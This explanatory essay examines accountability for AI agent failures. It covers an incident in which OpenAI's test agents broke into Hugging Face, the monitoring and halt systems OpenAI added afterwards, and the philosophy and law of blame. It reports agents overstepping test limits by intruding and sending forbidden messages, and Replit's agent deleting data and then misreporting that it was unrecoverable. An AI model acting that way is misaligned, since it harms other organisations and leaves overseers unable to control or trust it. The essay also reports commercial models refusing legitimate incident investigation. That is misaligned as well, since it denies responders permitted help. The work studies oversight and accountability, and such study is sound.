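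In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) argues that each group saw a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript could see a model behaving oddly, a security tool could register a suspicious login, and an engineer could see a service failing. Hugging Face saw an intruder. Each view suggested a different response, and nobody had the job of putting the views together.

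Singh concludes that more monitoring will not help on its own, because it produces more records without showing how they are connected. The events of July support this. On 17 July, OpenAI knew that someone had broken into Hugging Face, but it had no reason to suspect its own agents. Even the alert on 19 July did not point to Hugging Face. The connection became clear a day later, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two companies compared evidence.

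### Had the warnings come to seem normal?

Singh draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers judged the risk manageable, and each decision to fly made the next damaged seal easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

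Singh sees a similar danger in what happened at OpenAI. Restarting a repaired service can feel like a return to normal, so people treat the repair as reason enough to carry on and don't ask what the earlier failures mean for the test as a whole.

OpenAI's explanation focuses more on the models and the technical safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), training had encouraged some of the behaviour, and the tests ran without several protections that customers' versions have. One of the missing protections was an automatic system for checking models' written reasoning, which OpenAI had but did not run on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

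The company also accepts that weak escalation contributed, though the two accounts it published on the same day differ slightly. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the other account says they "should have".

OpenAI's claim about monitoring is plausible but does not address Singh's point. The company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour, so its evaluation favoured the monitor. More importantly, staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and let the test continue. A better alert with one day's notice would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

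The decision on 27 June is also the best evidence for Singh's reading, because the staff knew that agents were misusing the service and judged that the test could continue. There may be an innocent explanation, since suspicious activity in a test of hacking skills can look like a sign that the test is working.

"Structural secrecy", another idea from Vaughan's account of Challenger, fits the 5 July response better than normalisation does, because the leaders could not have come to accept messages they did not know about. It is her term for the way dividing up work keeps information from the people who need it. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

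Vaughan was also describing decisions made over several years, whereas OpenAI's warnings came within six weeks and went to different people. Hindsight makes all the warnings look clearer than they were. The on-call staff's decision would be easier to understand if they had dealt with 300 similar alerts that month, nearly all of them harmless, than if they had dealt with three, but OpenAI has not said how many there were. OpenAI's own account is the main evidence about these decisions, because the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrated on what the agents did.

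The evidence suggests that both explanations apply to OpenAI, and they call for different remedies. If the leaders lacked information, OpenAI needs a shared record that links a strange transcript in May to a security alert in June. If staff had the information and had grown used to it, a better record will not change their judgement, and someone outside the team has to make the decision.

Singh proposes that a safety team review findings from both research and security staff before work resumes. The team could demand changes beyond the repaired service, or refuse to approve a restart if the evidence is too weak. The company would record its reasons so that others could examine them later. The proposal also depends on better reporting, because a safety team that hears only about the repaired software would still approve the restart.

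### New rules for stopping

OpenAI already had a response plan for such incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from late May, around the time the first signs appeared. Under the plan, employees or automated monitoring can report an incident, and response teams then assess and contain it, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Despite this plan, the warnings did not reach the right people.

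After the incident, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that by mid-September the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. That could have helped the team that saw the messages in May.

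The system now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test would continue unless someone found a reason to stop it.

The deferral rule supports this default when the cost of asking is replaced by the cost of a pause. If a day's pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and an incident that nobody stops costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Few people can rule out a chance that small in half an hour, so most unresolved alerts should lead to a pause.

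But nearly all of those pauses would prove unnecessary. If one severe alert in 100 is real, staff will stop 99 harmless runs for each dangerous one, and researchers who keep losing a day's work will press them to clear alerts faster. So the person who decides whether an alert is false should not be someone whose own experiment is waiting. On the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, even the most junior sailor could suspend flight operations. OpenAI gives a narrower group, the people it pages, the option to end an experiment.

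### Thirty-five seconds

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) links the launch to an alert that had not led to the expected stop.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. A monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job that has to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, refuses the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, a delay OpenAI hopes to remove. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests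 until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

The permission check in the dispatch room had the opposite weakness, because it kept operating as before when its information stopped arriving. Refusing everything is safe for research, which can usually wait, but an ambulance service that did this would need dispatchers ready to take over.

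A list of the jobs an agent is running is probably more important than the speed of the halt, because an organisation cannot stop an agent quickly if it does not know where the agent is running. In July, OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, but it was 23 July before staff reported that all work with the main model's family had shut down. Six days later, they found another version still running.

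People also take much longer than the machinery. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying, and responders have another 30 minutes to decide. If both steps take the full time, the 35 seconds make up about 1% of the total, so eliminating them would hardly matter. An automatic halt could save nearly an hour.

OpenAI has begun to use automatic halts in some cases. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic halt suits a limit that is easy to define. It would be harder to write such a rule for messages between agents, because OpenAI trains some agents to work together and forbids only some of their communication.

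### Deciding to restart

A decision to restart a test needs more evidence than a decision to stop it, because restarting by mistake may repeat the failure, while stopping by mistake loses some time. But people are usually under pressure to restart on less evidence, because with each day of waiting the delay grows and the original alarm seems less urgent.

OpenAI opened the incident on 5 July and restarted its tests two days later. It was more cautious after 21 July. Staff had to clear each type of work separately, and even lower-risk security tests did not restart automatically. The company also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in August, when Fortune (2026) reported on the pause.

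The length of a pause is a poor guide to whether it is safe to resume. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks a laboratory should have enough time to meet a safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the flaw that responders had found, but the standard that mattered was whether agents would stay within the limits of the test.

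In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, could continue. The paper describes full safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, as a goal OpenAI has not yet reached. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release.

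These reviews could provide the wider judgement that Singh asks for, but they might not have caught the decision of 7 July, which was to resume a test rather than move a model to the next stage. In such a case, the rule on who can approve a restart matters more, especially if that person can see every earlier warning about the same agents.

### What would show that the rules work

The 35-second figure describes only the last step before a halt. To test the whole chain, OpenAI could plant a realistic early sign, such as a forbidden message, in a log that a research team reads. It could do this without telling the team, then measure the time until someone with authority makes a decision. Some of these drills should happen at night or when the usual contact is on holiday. In another drill, OpenAI could start a job that isn't on the official list and check whether anyone finds it.

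The record of real alerts would also be useful. If staff received 200 severe alerts in a year and never paused harmless work, they were probably dismissing alerts too easily, because nobody can identify every false alarm in half an hour. Some unnecessary pauses suggest that staff are using the rule. It would also help to know how often reviewers refused or delayed a restart, and whether people who stopped work over a false alarm suffered for it.

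The hardest test will come when a pause threatens an important launch. The Next Web quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom, who thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said its strength would depend partly on market pressure. Drills cannot create that pressure, but an outside body could get some idea of how well the rules work under it by comparing decisions made just before major launches with those made in quieter months.

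### When AI help is unavailable

During the same incident, Hugging Face's responders wanted AI models to help them analyse the attack, but the commercial models refused. According to the SANS Institute, the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The responders instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on computers they controlled.

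With AI help, the team worked out the order of events across its systems in about a day, a task that once took three or four. That figure is a panel's estimate from a single case, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that losing AI help could add days to an investigation. A delay that long would have left OpenAI's agents running for longer.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute advises organisations to keep an open-weight model in reserve on their own computers and to vet it before they need it. Running the model locally also keeps passwords and attack data inside the organisation. A reserve model costs money, and one that nobody has tried on real logs may fail in an emergency. Staff also need to be able to investigate without any model. Lee compares this to riding an ordinary bicycle instead of an electric one, which is slower but still gets there.

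If an organisation uses a central stop to halt all its agents because it doesn't yet know which one is misbehaving, it may also halt the ones that read its logs and could help it investigate. It could exempt those agents, but one of them might be the cause. A separate model with read-only access to copies of the logs would let the investigation continue while everything else is off.

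## What accountability means, and whether AI agents leave a gap in it

OpenAI published two accounts of how its agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but neither explains why on-call staff let the test continue in June, and readers cannot make the company explain it. An organisation that reveals a great deal about a failure is still not accountable for it if it can choose which questions to answer.

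### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which may be a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but the definition also suits a hospital or a software company.

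Suppose the city council calls the head of the ambulance service to a hearing about the match-day failure. The head is the actor and the council is the forum. The head has to attend, describe what happened and justify the decision to rely on a feed that could stall. Councillors ask why the cancel notice went to a dispatcher who was on the phone. They conclude that the service should have known about the stalling, and order it to suspend the agent until it has fixed the feed.

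If the head could read out a statement and leave, the council would learn only what the service chose to tell it. Bovens also insists that consequences must be possible, even if the forum imposes none, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it.

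By this definition, publishing an agent's complete records is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consulting residents before buying the agent doesn't count either, since accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from a looser use of the word, in which accountability is a virtue that people attribute to an organisation. A supplier that advertises "accountable AI" probably means the virtue. The buyer should ask which body could question the supplier after a failure, and what that body could do if the answers were poor.

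### Cause, blame and payment

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with causality, blameworthiness, accountability and liability. In the dispatch room, these do not all apply to the same party.

Something is causally responsible for a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, so people can be causally responsible without having done anything wrong. Blame also requires fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating people as blameworthy when their faulty actions caused the harm. Liability is a duty to compensate the victim or bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who were not at fault.

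| | Helped cause the delay? | At fault? | Must answer to a forum? | May have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | No, on the usual view | No | No |
| Dispatcher | Yes, by not cancelling | No, she was helping a caller | To her employer | Unlikely |
| Supplier | Yes, by running the check on the feed | Probably | To the city, under the contract | Perhaps |
| Telecoms company | Yes | Only if it could have prevented the stall | To the city, under the contract | Perhaps |
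| Ambulance service | Yes, through its rule and its feed | Probably | To the council and any regulator | Probably |

Someone can have to explain a failure without being to blame for it. If the head of the ambulance service had started the job that morning, nobody could fairly blame them, but they would still have to explain the failure to the council. A forum often needs the explanation to find out whether anyone was at fault.

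### Four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that, more and more often, nobody would answer for harm from computers. She identified four reasons, which Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues later applied to machine learning.

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. The dispatch agent's supplier may have built it on a language model that another company trained on data others collected. If the model handles emergency calls badly, its developer can say it never recommended that use, and the supplier can say nobody warned against it.

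Nissenbaum's second barrier is treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. Which bugs seem unavoidable changes over time, because once programmers have a tool that finds a certain error, leaving it in place looks careless. Machine learning has made it more plausible again to excuse errors as unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. When it misses one, its developers can reply that they had always expected errors in 6% of cases. But people decided that 94% was good enough, and they also decided whether a doctor would check for the remaining errors.

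People can also use a computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" makes this mistake easier with agents. Engineers use the word for a system that works without an instruction at every step, while philosophers influenced by Kant use it for a being that governs itself by moral principles it has accepted. A report that an agent "autonomously" deleted a database sounds like an explanation, but it leaves out whoever gave the agent permission to delete things.

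The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products, but their terms of service disclaim liability for the harm those products cause. The dispatch agent's supplier had a milder form of this protection, because its contract required it to fix only faults in the model.

Medsker and Virmani add speed to Nissenbaum's list. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, so no one could later be asked why they had not.

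These barriers hide or shield people who may well be responsible. An investigator with enough access could still find them, and Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a machine-learning system as a solvable technical problem. A more radical worry is that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The lifts in some tall buildings learn from the traffic and adjust themselves to cut waiting times. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) imagines one that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and her company loses a lot of money. The building's staff gave no command that caused this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

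Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and users of a machine that learns while it works cannot fully predict or control what it does.
3. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

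He leaves the third step unstated. He accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. For example, if an engineer on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with each radio signal taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm, society absorbs the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, and that we can't do without these machines because fixed programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control.

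He also does not think human supervision will always help. One of his examples is a system used to look for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check every result would defeat its purpose.

### How much control does responsibility require?

Critics of Matthias trace blame back to the choice to build or deploy a machine, just as we blame a drunk driver for choosing to drive, even if the driver had almost no control over the car when it crashed. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either nobody is to blame for the harm or the people who designed, made or regulated the machine are indirectly to blame. The lift's manufacturer, for example, knew that a machine that learns by trial and error will make errors, and could have added a rule that nobody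 waits more than five minutes.

Matthias partly anticipated this. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he considers that separate from responsibility for the particular failure. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. The drunk driver could have taken a taxi, but a rural clinic may have to choose between an imperfect machine and no diagnosis.

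The clinic can use this reply in its defence, but few of the deployers in the incidents described so far were in its position. Replit could have kept live data apart from test data, and did so afterwards. Crane's access token gave more access than he knew, and the company that issued it could have offered one with fewer permissions.

Matthias also sets the standard of foresight too high. He dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee anything about a particular lift. But if a bank knows that its agent misdirects one payment in a thousand, it can fairly be asked why it accepted that rate, even if it could not know which payment would go wrong.

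### Do makers and users really lack control?

The second step of the argument fits language-model agents less well than it fits the lift. Developers normally fix a model's internal settings before release, so the agent does not change them as it works, although it may keep notes from one job to the next. But nobody can predict what the agent will do by reading those settings, and it chooses its own methods.

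Approving an agent's actions may give a user less control than it seems to. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that people authorise tasks, while agents carry them out through long series of small operations. A user could approve forty-seven reasonable operations without approving the result. Medsker and Virmani put more weight on the control people exercise beforehand, because someone chose the agent's goal, training and permissions. In the same failure, the user who clicked "approve" may have had little control, while the manager who set the permissions had a lot.

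In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control of a system, neither of which depends on predicting its every action. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

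The dispatch agent failed the tracking condition. The city wanted an ambulance in the north that was free to leave, but the permission check responded to the word "idle" on a status feed. Whether the agent met the tracing condition depends on facts that a hearing could establish. If an engineer at the supplier knew that the feed kept old statuses and ran the check on it anyway, the failure traces back to that engineer. If nobody had thought about it, the agent failed the tracing condition too.

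When tracing fails, this account shows that meaningful control was missing, but not who is to blame. It is therefore more useful before deployment than afterwards. A city could refuse to switch the agent on until someone can explain how it behaves when a data link stalls and has accepted responsibility for that behaviour in writing.

### Could the machine be responsible?

Christian List compares AI systems with companies in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People hold a company responsible, even though it isn't a human being, because it can form judgements about what it ought to do and act on them. List tentatively argues that an AI system with similar abilities could also be held responsible. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), thinks that our ways of holding others responsible are already flexible enough to include machines.

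An agent can produce a justification when asked. But Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered, so a forum would need people to check what an agent tells it. The larger difficulty is imposing consequences. A company can pay a victim and dismiss managers. An operator can retrain an agent or take away its permissions, which may prevent the next failure, but the victim gets nothing from the agent, and the people who deployed it may face only light consequences.

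List suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to act as moral agents, or if someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. This proposal does not depend on settling the philosophical questions. Since nobody can yet show that an agent meets the first condition, a cautious regulator would insist that someone accept liability.

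### If no individual is to blame

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but nobody was convicted in a later manslaughter trial. Philip Pettit uses the case in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) to argue that a group can be responsible as a group, even when each member's fault looks too small to match the harm. Otherwise, he argues, people could organise themselves so that nobody could be held responsible for the harm they caused together.

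The ferry had no learning machine, so the case also supports those who deny that the gap is new. Matthias could reply that the inquiry found faults, whereas the lift case may have happened without anyone doing anything wrong. Collective responsibility also works better for one company than for a chain of them. The ambulance service, the supplier and the telecoms company never decided anything together, so they are hard to treat as a single group that made a choice.

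John Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option wrongs someone, such as two equally urgent calls and one ambulance. A dispatcher who makes that choice may feel guilty for years. If she passes the choice to a colleague, the colleague may feel guilty instead. A machine could make the choice and spare everyone that guilt, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

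This is persuasive for true dilemmas, but they are probably a small share of what agents do. The match-day failure wasn't a dilemma, because the right decision with correct information was to leave number 4 where it was. Organisations would also be tempted to describe ordinary mistakes as tragic choices. Even in a real dilemma, somebody has to justify the rule the agent follows when two calls are equally urgent.

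Even if Matthias's argument succeeds, it threatens accountability less than it first appears to, because it concerns blame. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs only an actor with a duty to explain and justify their conduct, and a city can create that duty before it switches the agent on. The head of the ambulance service might convince the council that everyone took reasonable care and the harm was nobody's fault, but the council would still have had its answers and could still order changes. If nobody has the duty, the city does have a gap, but it could have closed that gap without answering Matthias's argument.

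### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who deserves only part of the blame, or none of it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This risk of blaming whoever was nearest differs from the one Matthias fears, that a harm will leave nobody to blame.

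Less than two weeks after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had cut back the emergency water supply, but they had no direct reading of the water level. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began, and had kept the plant running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft stall (lose lift). The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft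 hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the pilots' training and the way the aircraft presented information, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish also notes that regulators, when certifying an autopilot, count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover itself goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

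In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a person, and Uber's system had switched off the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

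The Uber case also shows a difficulty with the idea, which is that the people blamed made real mistakes. The driver was probably streaming a television programme at the time, and a pilot on Flight 447 pulled the nose up. Elish claims that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control, but there is no agreed way to measure either. She also chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is.

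Elish gives one counterexample, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians' screens indicated that no dose had been delivered, so they repeated the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and because the story broke only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes news at once and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

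The dispatcher would be in that position. A reporter could learn on the first evening that she had a cancel button and sixty seconds to use it, while the stalled link, the shared feed and the supplier's design decision might take weeks to emerge. Some organisations make this worse by naming as an agent's "responsible person" someone who cannot change its permissions or switch it off. The organisation can then give the forum a name, even though that person could not have prevented the harm.

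### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that people blame AI systems, and that the blame depends on who chose the method. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants in Britain and the United States short stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In one of their five studies, about 160 people each read one of three versions, then rated the AI's and the user's blame separately from 0 to 100.

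| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

Letting the AI choose the method shifted much of the blame away from the user, but letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. Most agents used at work resemble the version that chose only the method, since someone sets them a task and they find a way to do it. Users still received a fair amount of blame, even though the request itself was innocent.

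In another of the studies, a human followed the AI's suggestion to make money and chose to hack. People gave that human a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. When the story added a developer who had skipped security tests, ratings of the user fell while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The user's score also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, even though the user did nothing differently. This suggests that describing a system in more detail can spread the blame more thinly, as the problem of many hands would predict, although Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups that gave these two scores separately.

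A court cannot hold an AI system liable, because AI systems are not legal persons. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign the AI's share of the blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four imaginary cases and divide the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

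Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so most often when the company had also contributed to the harm. In a case about lost data, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking, and gave the company no separate blame because it wasn't directly involved in the deletion. This is almost exactly the scapegoating that Nissenbaum described. Jurors who thought of everyday AI systems as having plans or feelings were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

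Three jurors began with identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript, but then reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, so that the victim's 10% became 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 12%. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, even though the facts had not changed.

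How often blame "leaks" in this way depends on who one thinks should take on the AI's share. If the company should absorb all of it, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is safer because it doesn't assume that the company should bear the AI's entire share. It may still be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds.

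In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants also found fault with the human user in every scenario, often for not understanding the system's limits or not switching to another system. Experienced AI users were especially likely to blame poor prompting.

These studies mostly concern people who give an AI instructions, not people who supervise one. The closest evidence on supervisors comes from cars that a person and a machine control together. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less, as Elish would expect. But Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. A better test for organisations would be to give jurors the match-day case, with the dispatcher free in one version and busy with a caller in the other. If they blamed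 her equally in both, they would be ignoring how much control she had, which would show that the crumple zone is real.

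## Who is liable in law, and who pays

Jurors in an experiment can assign an AI 15% of the fault, but a real court has to find a person or an organisation to pay. Suppose the man who collapsed in the north died, and his family wants compensation because the ambulance arrived nine minutes late. Few countries have special rules for harm caused by AI agents, so the family would have to use an existing legal route.

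### Four routes to compensation

| Route | Claim after the match-day failure | What the claimant must prove | Where the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Family against the city or the supplier | A duty of care, a careless act and harm that it caused | The court may find no duty, or the man might have died anyway |
| Product liability | Family against the supplier | A defect, harm and a link between them | The law may not treat software as a product |
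| Contract | City against the supplier | A broken promise and a loss | The contract covers only faults in the model |
| Liability for others | Family against the city | That an employee was careless at work | The dispatcher was busy helping a caller, and the agent is not an employee |

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes explain it with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

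cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a check for out-of-date data would cost the city $20,000 a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of a death that a court would value at $5 million. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, so the city should have bought the check.

The family must also show that the city owed the man a duty. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable for an unexplained delay in reaching a patient whose call it had accepted. The court added that a case about how a service allocates scarce ambulances might be different. The city would argue that moving number 4 was that kind of decision, and that it happened before the man collapsed.

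Proving the cause may be even harder. Suppose 30% of such patients survive if an ambulance arrives in five minutes, and 10% if it takes fourteen. Many courts ask whether the patient would more likely than not have lived if the ambulance had arrived in five minutes. His chance would have been only 30%, so the family would lose. A hundred such delays would cause about twenty extra deaths, yet no family could win compensation under this test. Some legal systems, including France's, avoid this result by compensating for the lost chance of survival.

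Under strict product liability, a supplier pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the supplier was careful. In the United States, it is still unclear when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the parties agreed to settle before a court could decide the question at trial.

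A contract usually binds only those who signed it, and suppliers write most contracts for AI agents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a company that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if the agent destroyed $100,000 worth of work. Banks can also shift losses by contract. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

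The last route makes employers pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. If the family can show that the dispatcher was careless, the city must pay, but no matching rule covers a careless AI agent. The family's lawyers therefore have a reason to blame the dispatcher, even if the family is angrier about the feed. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose closing this gap by judging AI agents against objective standards of behaviour and holding the people and companies that use them responsible for the result. The city could then no longer avoid liability by showing that every employee had behaved reasonably.

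### What courts have decided

After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could pay full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's written policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

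Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether a supplier should share the cost, though a lot of money often depends on that question when an agent fails.

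*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. In April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Florida at about 62 miles an hour while he bent to look for a dropped phone, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. He hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing encouraged them to trust the system too much.

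In August 2025 a jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

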